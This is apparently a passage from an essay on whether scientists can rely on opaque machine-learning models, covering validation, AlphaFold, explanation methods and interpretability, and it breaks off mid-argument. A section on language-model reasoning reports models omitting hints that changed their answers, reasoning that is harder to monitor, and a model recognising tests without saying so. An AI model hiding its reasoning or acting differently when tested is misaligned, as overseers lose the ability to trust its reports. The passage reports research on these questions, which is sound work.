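Robustness analysis helps when measurements are scarce. Researchers compare models that differ in structure and see which results they share. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into cells connected by travel and assumed that people within a cell mix evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the simpler cell model gave a 5–10% larger share of people affected. The epidemiologists traced this difference to the assumption of even mixing, so they had better reason to believe the predicted timing of the peak than the predicted size of the epidemic.

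Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share a source of error. If the tumour laboratory retrains its network from different starting weights and gets the fifth group again, the group is unlikely to be an accident of training, but it could still come from an error in the gene measurements. Measuring proteins in the same tumours would be a better check.

Programmers tend to keep techniques that work, so the use of an established technique is also some reason to trust a new model. But success may not carry over to new conditions. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system included software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity was too large for the number format the software used to store it. About 37 seconds after launch, the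 rocket broke up and destroyed itself.

The last ground for relying on a model is expert knowledge. Experts choose the model's assumptions and decide what range of results is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, although it matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Expert knowledge helps little with the fifth group of tumours, because the pathologist has no expectations about that group.

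### What a high score leaves out

A model can do very well on tests even when scientists have no reason to believe what it appears to show. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To check that the network hadn't merely memorised the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

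Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that the network was still unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and on social and economic conditions, and Wu and Zhang included none of these in the model. In this newer version of the theory, technical performance is only one type of evidence for reliability. Another is how well a model incorporates the relevant scientific concepts and theories. A third comes from the wider community, whose members debate the results, test the model and try to replicate its findings. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats the extra accuracy that people and AI can achieve together as a further sign of reliability.

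The newer version of reliabilism is more convincing than a simple count of successes, but it departs somewhat from the original aim of justifying a model's outputs without asking why the model produces them. To decide whether a network uses a sensible concept of criminality, people need at least some idea of what its inputs and labels stand for.

Humphreys thought in 2020 that a single error, if serious enough, could oblige us to stop calling a system reliable, even though it hardly changes the system's success rate. For example, a facial recognition system might identify suspects correctly for years and then place an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán replies that such errors often reveal a fault in the evidence for reliability. The evidence may hold only under certain conditions, as when engineers tested a system on bare faces before a pandemic made people wear masks. It may be of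 the wrong kind, as with the criminal faces. Or it may be incomplete. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged one woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, a possibility that nobody had considered when assessing the program.

Durán also allows researchers to still call a program reliable after an error if the error doesn't recur when they run the program again under similar conditions, since it may have been a random fault. This test is of little use for a neural network whose weights are frozen, because the network will normally return the same output for the same input, whether or not the output is correct.

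### Suggesting a claim and justifying it

How much evidence a model needs depends on what scientists do with its output. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) argues that opacity does no harm to scientists' knowledge if they can check the output independently. Opacity becomes a problem when they treat the output itself as a claim about the world and have only the model to support it.

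A network can suggest an idea that people then justify in another way. Mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others, then examined which of those mattered most to the prediction. This led them to a conjecture and then a theorem, which they proved without relying on the network.

Astronomers can use networks in much the same way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a search of the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for asteroid trails. A network trained on the work of 11,482 volunteers found 2,487 new candidates, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68%. Because they checked the candidates before publishing, the network only had to save them time. The 68% rate would be alarming if they had published every candidate as an asteroid.

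The tumour laboratory could likewise treat its fifth group as a suggestion and look for a mutation or protein that those tumours share. But it wants to publish a paper stating that a fifth subtype exists, so the network's output is part of the justification for that claim.

Duede finds that none of the familiar reasons for believing something is reliable fit a network that scientists use in this way. The general record of deep learning doesn't help, partly because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away. A particular network's score on test data is better evidence, but relying on it assumes that new cases will resemble the test cases. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on a test but behave very differently in use. In some fields, extreme events are also common enough that even a large test set will miss many kinds of them. Scientists could discard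 the bad networks if they could see what each one had learned, but opacity prevents them from seeing it.

Scientists can rely on an instrument they don't understand because, under the right conditions, a physical process ensures the result. In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, and this frees more electrons until there is a measurable charge. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on their telescopes even though they couldn't explain how the lenses magnified. A neural network is a mathematical function with no such physical connection to its subject, which makes it more like a simulation. But scientists rely on simulations because they know which principles the program applies and when those principles hold, and they don't know this about the rule a network has learned.

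Relying on an opaque model also differs from relying on an expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still accept the theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have checked the proof. Duede is willing to suppose that a network has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can evaluate those reasons. A researcher who accepts the output is therefore not relying, even indirectly, on a person who has the evidence.

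Duede finds the networks' successes too impressive to conclude that scientists are wrong to rely on them. Duede thinks philosophers need a new account of what justifies this reliance, perhaps one based on experiments that scientists perform on the networks themselves.

The case against relying on test scores alone is strong, and Durán would agree. The comparison with instruments is less decisive. Astronomers learned the limits of their telescopes by testing them, and scientists can test networks too, but they can't generalise as far from the results. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly be accurate at 25, whereas a network may fail on an image that differs by a few pixels from one it classified correctly. Scientists therefore have to test a network more densely than a thermometer, and on cases closer to those they will use it for.

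### Evidence that connects the model to the world

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan restates an earlier argument that the obstacle to learning from a model is often *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. Sullivan compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles in photographs, and did better than dermatologists on new images. The other, by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.

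Doctors already had good evidence that the look of a mole can indicate cancer, and this evidence firmly links the melanoma network to the disease. Wang and Kosinski wanted to support the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, but the connection they proposed between face shape and orientation is scientifically controversial. Closer inspection showed that their network depended heavily on make-up and hairstyle, so it could be accurate without providing any evidence about hormones.

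Sullivan writes about understanding, which scientists can lack even when a result is reliable, but the argument also applies to reliance. The same network may be good enough to predict something and useless as support for a theory about it. The tumour laboratory has firm links for its four familiar groups but only the relapse rates for the fifth. An experiment on living cells from tumours in the fifth group would probably strengthen that link more than any examination of the model's 18 million weights.

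It is reasonable to require a stronger link when an error would do more harm, a consideration philosophers call *inductive risk*. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough. Sullivan applies this to opaque models. When the stakes are higher, scientists need better outside evidence that the patterns in the model exist in the world, and better evidence that they have correctly identified which patterns the model uses. They need much more of both for the face network than for a network that reads handwritten numbers, because governments and others have used theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics.

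The philosopher of probability Richard Jeffrey objected to early versions of this argument in the 1950s. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. The usual answer is that somebody still has to decide whether the evidence for the reported probability is good enough. Jeffrey's advice is also hard to follow with an opaque model, because its probabilities may be wrong in ways that only further testing reveals. The tumour laboratory could reasonably tell biologists today that the fifth group deserves study, but it would need far more evidence before telling doctors to give those patients a harsher chemotherapy.

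### AlphaFold

Biologists have unusually good evidence about the accuracy of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein structures. Every two years since 1994, the CASP competition has asked research groups to predict protein structures that other scientists have determined but not yet published. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Since the answers aren't public, nobody can fit a model to them, even by accident. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where scores around 90 are roughly as good as an experiment. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

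AlphaFold also estimates its own errors, giving each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Biologists generally treat a score above 90 as very reliable, and one below 50 as a sign that this part of the protein may have no fixed shape. AlphaFold separately estimates how accurately it has placed one part of the protein relative to another. When DeepMind ran AlphaFold2 on nearly all human proteins, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70 and 36% above 90.

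AlphaFold2's confidence scores can be misleading. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental maps of protein crystals. Many matched remarkably well, but some very confident predictions had details in the wrong place or whole sections at the wrong angle. AlphaFold2 also tends to return a single shape for proteins that switch between several, is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and poorly predicts how a single mutation changes a structure. Terwilliger and colleagues advise biologists to treat its predictions as very useful hypotheses.

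Many structural biologists rely on structures predicted by opaque models. A crystallographer can use a predicted structure as a first guess when interpreting X-ray data, and correct it wherever it doesn't fit the data. In other work, nobody checks the structure. Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* describes drug researchers who take a predicted structure from a database, use other software to design molecules that fit it, and test only the molecules in the laboratory.

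Zakharova asks whether such unchecked predictions are scientific knowledge. Three claims seem plausible separately but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human being knows it or has any way to access it.

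The first claim fits how scientists behave, since they use predicted and measured structures in much the same way. To support the second, Zakharova imagines a guru who keeps correctly predicting which future discoveries will deserve a Nobel Prize. The guru's good record wouldn't make the next prediction scientific knowledge. As for the third, if a sealed box of information fell from the sky, it would be odd to say that science already knew what was in it. But biologists have no general theory of how proteins fold. If AlphaFold's predictions follow from a principle, only the network contains it.

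Zakharova gives up the third claim, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as an institution rather than to individual minds. For Bird, something counts as scientific knowledge if it can take the form of a statement, comes from a system that filters out falsehoods, and feeds into further research. Zakharova thinks AlphaFold's predictions meet these conditions, and that its hidden principle arguably does too.

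This solution makes the large assumption that AlphaFold has learned principles of protein folding. Zakharova grants that it may have learned shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins really fold, but sets the question aside. If it has, the network contains no principle for scientists to know. It seems safer to weaken the second claim, so that an untested prediction can also be knowledge if it comes from enough data by methods that reliably filter out errors. Zakharova objects that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable, and that knowing a success rate is like knowing the odds of a lottery, which doesn't tell you whether your own ticket will lose. But lottery tickets all have the same odds, whereas AlphaFold's confidence scores distinguish good predictions from bad ones, and biologists have compared those scores with experiments.

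Zakharova also argues that computational reliabilism can't account for AlphaFold, because nobody can validate a prediction for a protein whose structure is unknown. This goes too far, since every structure in CASP is unknown to the predictors, and validation always involves testing a method on some cases to rely on it in others. The difficulty is deciding which proteins are similar enough to those in the tests. Even then, a biologist who wants to know a protein's general shape can accept errors that would ruin the design of a drug.

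### Black holes, where nobody can check the answer

Experimenters can eventually determine a protein's structure, but nobody will ever take a close-up photograph of a black hole to compare with the published images. The Event Horizon Telescope, which produced those images, combines radio dishes around the world. Its data are so sparse that many very different images fit them, so astronomers need algorithms with built-in assumptions to choose among the images.

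The astronomers made the first images without machine learning, running several algorithms with different assumptions and comparing the results. A ring appeared consistently, but bright spots on it moved depending on the method, so the team treated them as artefacts.

Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could rely on opaque networks in the same way if they trained the networks on a wide range of physical possibilities, tracked any bias that the design introduced, and tested them in conditions that other methods have already explored. This would be enough for monitoring a known black hole at the resolution of the existing images. To go beyond that, astronomers would need several independent methods that lead to the same result.

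The machine learning method PRIMO doesn't meet the last condition. It produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots which fine details usually accompany the coarse features that the telescopes can detect, and it fills them in accordingly, so part of the sharpness comes from the simulations. The simulations also assumed a black hole mass derived partly from the original image, which was made with the same data, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it looks. PRIMO did give accurate results in tests, even when its developers trained it on patterns unrelated to black holes. Doboszewski and Elder still conclude that astronomers shouldn't rely on details finer than the telescopes can resolve, although these may be useful as predictions for future observations.

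PRIMO isn't a neural network, and people can follow its algorithm fairly well. The extra detail it produces is doubtful because no independent evidence supports it. This is Sullivan's point about links, and here understanding the model better would not help.

### How good test results mislead

A model's high test score can be accurate and still mislead researchers about how the model will perform later. One cause is that the model relies on a shortcut. In one demonstration, a network that classified photographs of wolves and huskies relied on the snow in the background. Testing it on held-out photographs won't expose this if the wolves in those photographs also stand in snow. For the same reason, finding the fifth group again at the third hospital doesn't rule out late freezing as its cause, since all three hospitals might have done it.

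Another cause is *data leakage*, in which information that wouldn't be available in real use gets into a model's training. This would happen if the laboratory used all 3,000 patients to choose the 50 genes for its cheaper test, then measured the test's accuracy on 600 of the same patients. It could also happen without the laboratory's knowledge if the commercial cleaning program adjusts each sample using all the others.

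In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and a later update of their list raised the count to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods, and the advantage disappeared when they corrected the errors. Their counts show that leakage is widespread but not how common it is, because they include only papers that someone checked.

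Even a flawless test becomes misleading if the model is then used on a different population. Sullivan notes that the melanoma network was accurate only on white skin because its training data were biased. Cosmologists trained another network to estimate, from a single simulated galaxy, how much matter its simulated universe contained. It was accurate to within about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program.

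In these examples the model gets worse at recognising what it is looking for. A positive result can also become less reliable when the model works exactly as well as before, simply because the thing it looks for is rarer. Suppose that the laboratory's 50-gene test has a recall of 90%, which medical researchers call its *sensitivity*, and a *specificity* of 90%, so it correctly clears 90% of the tumours outside the fifth group. If a share p of all tumours belong to the group, the test's precision, or the probability that a flagged tumour really belongs, is

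0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The laboratory first tries the test on a set in which half the tumours belong to the fifth group, because a balanced set is convenient. It then offers the test to the third hospital, where 9% of tumours belong to that group, and to a screening programme where 5% do. The results per 1,000 patients are as follows.

| Share in the fifth group | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
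|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 9% | 81 | 91 | 47% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% |

The test is 90% accurate overall in all three places. But in the screening programme, about two out of three positive results are wrong, because so few patients belong to the group that the 10% of other patients wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of members correctly flagged. A doctor who relied on the 90% figure and started harsher treatment after each positive result would usually be treating the wrong patient. The doctor could, however, safely use a negative result to rule out the fifth group.

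A second test with the same accuracy would help. If the laboratory applied it to the 140 flagged patients, about 50 would test positive again, and about 81% of those would belong to the group. This assumes that the two tests make their errors independently. If both react to late freezing, they will wrongly flag many of the same patients, and the second result will add much less.

### Deciding whether a reliability claim applies

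A reliability figure describes a class of cases, and each case belongs to many classes. Suppose a 70-year-old woman at a fourth hospital, who has already had chemotherapy for an earlier cancer, tests positive for the fifth group. Positive results might be right 60% of the time for women over 65 but 20% for people who have had chemotherapy. Whether a process counts as reliable thus depends on how broadly one describes it. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it is a long-standing objection to reliabilism.

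Someone has to judge which differences between patients matter, and this requires knowledge of tumours and of how hospitals handle them. The statistician can't avoid that judgement by running the test again or by defining the class ever more narrowly, because the class will soon contain too few patients to be informative. The pathologist may know, for example, that the earlier chemotherapy could have changed the activity of many of the 50 genes, while age hardly affects them. Researchers can make this judgement without understanding the network's weights, although knowing which genes mattered most to the result would make it easier.

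They also have to be willing to act on it. If the laboratory has never tested treated patients, the oncologist should tell the woman's doctor that nobody knows how accurate the test is for someone like her, even if its published accuracy is high.

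## Can explanation methods make an opaque model open to judgement?

The pathologist should reject the 70-year-old woman's positive result if it depends on genes that her earlier chemotherapy altered, but the network's output doesn't show which genes affected the result. The laboratory could replace the network with a model that people can read, use a separate method to explain the network's outputs, or examine what happens inside the network. Each approach would help the pathologist only if it could provide a good reason to reject a wrong result.

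### Models simple enough to read

Suppose the laboratory replaces the 50-gene network with a points system. A tumour gets two points if gene A is overactive, two if gene B is silent, and one each if genes C and D are overactive. A tumour with four or more points goes in the fifth group. The woman's tumour has four points, from genes A and B. The pathologist knows that chemotherapy can silence gene B, so she deducts two points and rejects the result. A colleague can dispute her claim about gene B without knowing anything about neural networks.

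The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that researchers often lose nothing by choosing a model people can read. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, quotes her as calling it "a myth" that such a model must be less accurate. Her claim concerns structured data, such as a table whose columns already mean something to people. With such data, deep neural networks often do no better than a short list of rules or logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and turns the sum into a probability. A table of gene activity fits this description fairly well, so the laboratory should at least try a readable model before settling for an opaque one.

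Rudin makes this comparison on data that researchers have already prepared, and the preparation can be opaque too. The points system would still use measurements from the commercial cleaning program, and an error introduced by that program would look like a property of the tumour.

Readable models are less accurate than opaque ones when the data have no meaningful columns. One pixel of a tissue slide or one letter of a genome means little by itself, and networks do well largely because they find useful combinations that nobody has defined. Neuroscientists got better predictions when they replaced brightness and colour with a network's activations, and nobody has built a readable model that predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold. Peters accepts that scientists may be unable to replace some opaque models without losing accuracy.

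Researchers can also easily infer too much from a readable model. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so one points system might use gene B while an equally accurate one uses gene E. The pathologist could use either system to reject a result, but neither would show which gene matters to the disease.

### Explaining an output afterwards

If the laboratory keeps its network, it can try post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output after the network has produced it. The explanation has to simplify, because one that matched the network in every detail would be just as hard to understand.

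The most common methods are feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it affected the output. One of them, in silico mutagenesis, changes a DNA sequence one letter at a time and records how the output changes. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.90 that the protein GATA1 binds to the sequence CAGATACT. The method replaces each letter in turn with each of the three alternatives and averages the three resulting probabilities for that position.

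| Letter | C | A | G | A | T | A | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability after the change | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Importance (the drop from 0.90) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The large drops all come from the letters GATA, which biologists know to be the core of this protein's binding site. This gives them a reason to accept the prediction. If the large drops had come from letters elsewhere, biologists would have had a reason to doubt it.

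This method can fail if the sequence contains the site twice. Let a and b stand for the two copies, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and suppose the network computes

f = min(1, a + b)

f is 1 when both copies are present and stays 1 if either is destroyed, so in silico mutagenesis gives every letter an importance of zero. Another method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank sequence, raises a and b together from 0 to 1, and adds up the slope of f for each input along the way. The slope is 1 until both inputs reach ½ and 0 after that, so each copy receives a score of ½. Both calculations are correct. The scores differ because in silico mutagenesis measures the effect of changing one letter while the rest stay the same, whereas integrated gradients divides the whole output among the inputs.

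Real networks produce many such disagreements. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, applied five attribution methods to three networks that predict where five proteins bind to DNA. The average correlation between any two methods' rankings of the letters in a sequence was at most 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The closest pair of methods shared only about 13 of their 20 most important letters.

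Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were faithful, that is, whether they reflected what the network had used. They blanked out the letters that a method ranked highest, a few at a time. If the ranking is faithful, the predicted probability should fall quickly. Integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis did relatively well, but no method was best throughout. For two proteins, SP1 and TBP, the probability stayed close to 1 for most of the test, whichever method had chosen the letters. These proteins bind in regions rich in particular letters, and the network may have responded to the overall mixture. In that case, no short list of letters could have explained its output. The test itself may mislead, because a sequence full of blanks is unlike real DNA and the network may react to the blanks.

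The researchers then compared the explanations with binding sites that other scientists had found by experiment. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, the region that each method marked as most important typically overlapped the real site by more than half. For SP1 and TBP there was almost no overlap. A biologist couldn't tell from such an explanation alone whether it was unfaithful to the network or the network had learned a shortcut. If the network has learned a shortcut, she should distrust its prediction, but if only the explanation is wrong, the prediction may be fine.

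Researchers seldom look for these problems. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% applied only one explanation method. Nearly half judged explanations by eye, most reported one to three successful examples, and fewer than 3% checked the explanations with laboratory experiments.

An explanation method can give convincing results even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons and didn't correct for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that attribution and several other methods can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation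 as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. The tumour laboratory could run its attribution method on an untrained copy of its network. If the method ranked the same genes highest, the laboratory could learn little from that ranking about what training had produced.

The pathologist can check the result for the woman's tumour without a ranking of all 50 genes. The computer scientist can set the genes that chemotherapy affects to values typical of untreated patients and run the network again. If the network no longer places the tumour in the fifth group, the positive result depended on those genes, and the pathologist has a reason to reject it. Creel hopes transparency will expose this sort of artefact. But the pathologist has to suspect the right genes first, and the network could respond unpredictably if the altered values form a combination that no real patient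 has.

### Hypotheses from inside a model

Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these activations as a much longer list of numbers called features. For any one input, nearly all the features are zero, which gives researchers some hope of working out what each one represents.

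In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described using this technique on Pleiades, a network that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and another company, Prima Mente, built the network. The researchers expected Pleiades to depend mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. But nine features in the network's last layer accounted for most of its ability to detect Alzheimer's, and all nine closely followed fragment length.

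This gave them a hypothesis they could test without the network. They built a logistic regression from fragment lengths alone, using data from 81 people. They kept the 11 of 2,478 candidate measurements that were selected in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the data. On 25 people from a separate group, the model scored 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. A model using methylation scored 0.55, one using the cell types the DNA came from 0.54, and one using all three 0.84.

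These scores are very uncertain because they come from only 25 people. The 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so it is too early to say that fragment length is the better signal. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Most of Pleiades remains unexplained, because the nine features describe what is in its last layer but not how a network with seven billion adjustable numbers produces it.

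Still, a doctor can challenge the 11 measurements in a way that isn't possible with Pleiades. For instance, if a blood sample stood too long before processing, DNA from dying blood cells may have changed the mixture of lengths, and the doctor could reject the result for that reason.

A feature may work less well on data its discoverers didn't examine. The developers of Evo 2, a network trained on the genomes of many species, reported a feature that becomes active on prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal representations scored 0.680, and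 the best specialised tool scored about 0.79.

Biologists can check a suspected prophage without understanding any of these models, by looking for genes that a virus needs, such as those for its head and tail. Lindsey and colleagues did this for 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but that were missing from the published annotations. They judged only 22 to be likely viruses and rejected the others for reasons drawn from virology.

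Much of what researchers find inside biological networks has no such interpretation yet. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) catalogues more than 107,000 features in Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched entries in databases of known biology. The unmatched features could be noise or undiscovered biology. The features captured which genes and proteins belong together, but very little about which genes control which others. Results are better for a narrower target. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) presents a compact, readable algorithm for blood cell development, extracted from scGPT.

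*From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes from this mixed record that interpretability methods explain the model, not the world. This limit matters more when researchers want to accept a hypothesis than when they want to reject an output. If a doctor knows that a diagnosis depends on DNA fragment length and that the sample was badly handled, that is enough to reject the diagnosis. To conclude that Alzheimer's disease changes how DNA breaks up, biologists would need experiments on the disease itself.

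### How readable are single neurons?

Researchers took up sparse autoencoders because a network's individual units, or neurons, seemed unreadable. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have extended a single job step by step. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally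 "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single job.

Others have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of an autoencoder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a separate model predicted with 95% accuracy which passages would activate a neuron. The test was fairly easy because the other passages were random text, and the team still found some neurons that combine unrelated functions.

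In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron may still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. For example, one contributes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

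*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), is mainly about the number of neurons involved. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost as good as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

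Both sides could be right, because a scientist might be able to look up what any one of 286,000 neurons does and still be unable to weigh them all when judging an answer. She would need a summary, and someone would have to check that it was faithful.

The results may also carry over poorly to science. Language models learn from text, which people wrote using concepts they already had, so it is not surprising that many of their neurons have functions people can name. A neuron in the tumour network could have a single function and still respond to a mixture of genes that biologists have no name for. As testingthewaters (2026) observes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, outsiders also don't know whether these techniques work on commercial models whose designs are secret.

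### A language model's written reasoning

Unlike the tumour network, a language model can give reasons for its answer in plain English. Whether a scientist can adopt this text as her own account of a result depends on what she uses it for. If the text is a proof or a calculation, she can check each step and defend the conclusion herself, even if the model reached it another way. But if she relies on the model's judgement and uses the text to show what that judgement was based on, the text has to be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

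In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

Newer models may leave more of their reasoning out of what they write. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A scientist can therefore infer less from finding nothing suspicious in a model's written reasons, though these findings don't show that those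 reasons are false.

Researchers can examine a model's activations for information that its text omits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. When Anthropic used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions also need checking, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

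Suppose the tumour laboratory gives a language model a patient's file and asks whether the tumour belongs in the fifth group. The model answers yes and cites a missing receptor. The pathologist can check on the slide that the receptor is missing, but this doesn't show that its absence influenced the answer. If the file's header contains the tumour network's label, "group 5", the language model may have copied it, and the laboratory would be counting the network's classification twice. To test this, the pathologist can delete the header and ask again. If the answer changes, she should not treat the first answer as independent support for the network's classification, however sensible the written reasons were.

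## Can anyone take responsibility for a result that nobody can fully trace?

The pathologist needs the computer scientist to reset the genes that chemotherapy affects and run the tumour network again. She doesn't read code, so she couldn't tell a careful test from a careless one, or from a result the computer scientist had made up. Most scientists are in this position with many of their colleagues. The Royal Society of London, created in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take no one's word for it". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* observes that scientists rely on one another everywhere, even when they repeat each other's experiments.

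In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig asked whether people can be justified in believing something when they haven't examined the evidence, couldn't examine it competently, and might not understand it if an expert showed it to them. He thought they can if they have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for believing it. The same applies within a research team. None of the four people in the tumour laboratory has the whole case for the fifth subtype. If the subtype exists, either only the group as a whole can know it, or each member can know it by trusting the others for part of the evidence. Hardwig concluded in 1991 that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

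### Why reliance isn't enough between colleagues

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal. Someone who relies on a faulty thermometer may be disappointed but is not betrayed, because only a person can betray someone. Scientists depend on colleagues, who can betray them by inventing data, working with blatant carelessness or stealing ideas. Torsten Wilholt has stressed that colleagues also make value judgements on each other's behalf. When the tumour laboratory's statistician decides how to count patients who moved away before three years had passed, the choice may make the relapse rate look too high or too low. The oncologist has to trust the statistician to weigh those two errors acceptably.

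Scientists support this trust by training newcomers, reviewing papers and keeping records so that others can check their work later. These controls reduce the need for trust but do not remove it, because people still have to keep the records honestly and review the papers carefully.

Some philosophers use "trust" more loosely. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that when we have a sound inductive basis for trusting unexplainable AI systems, the case for doing so is stronger than one critic allowed. In Baier's terms this is closer to reliance, and it does not settle who is responsible when the system fails.

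### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that opaque models don't fit this account of how scientists know things collectively. Her argument has five steps.

1. Scientists depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
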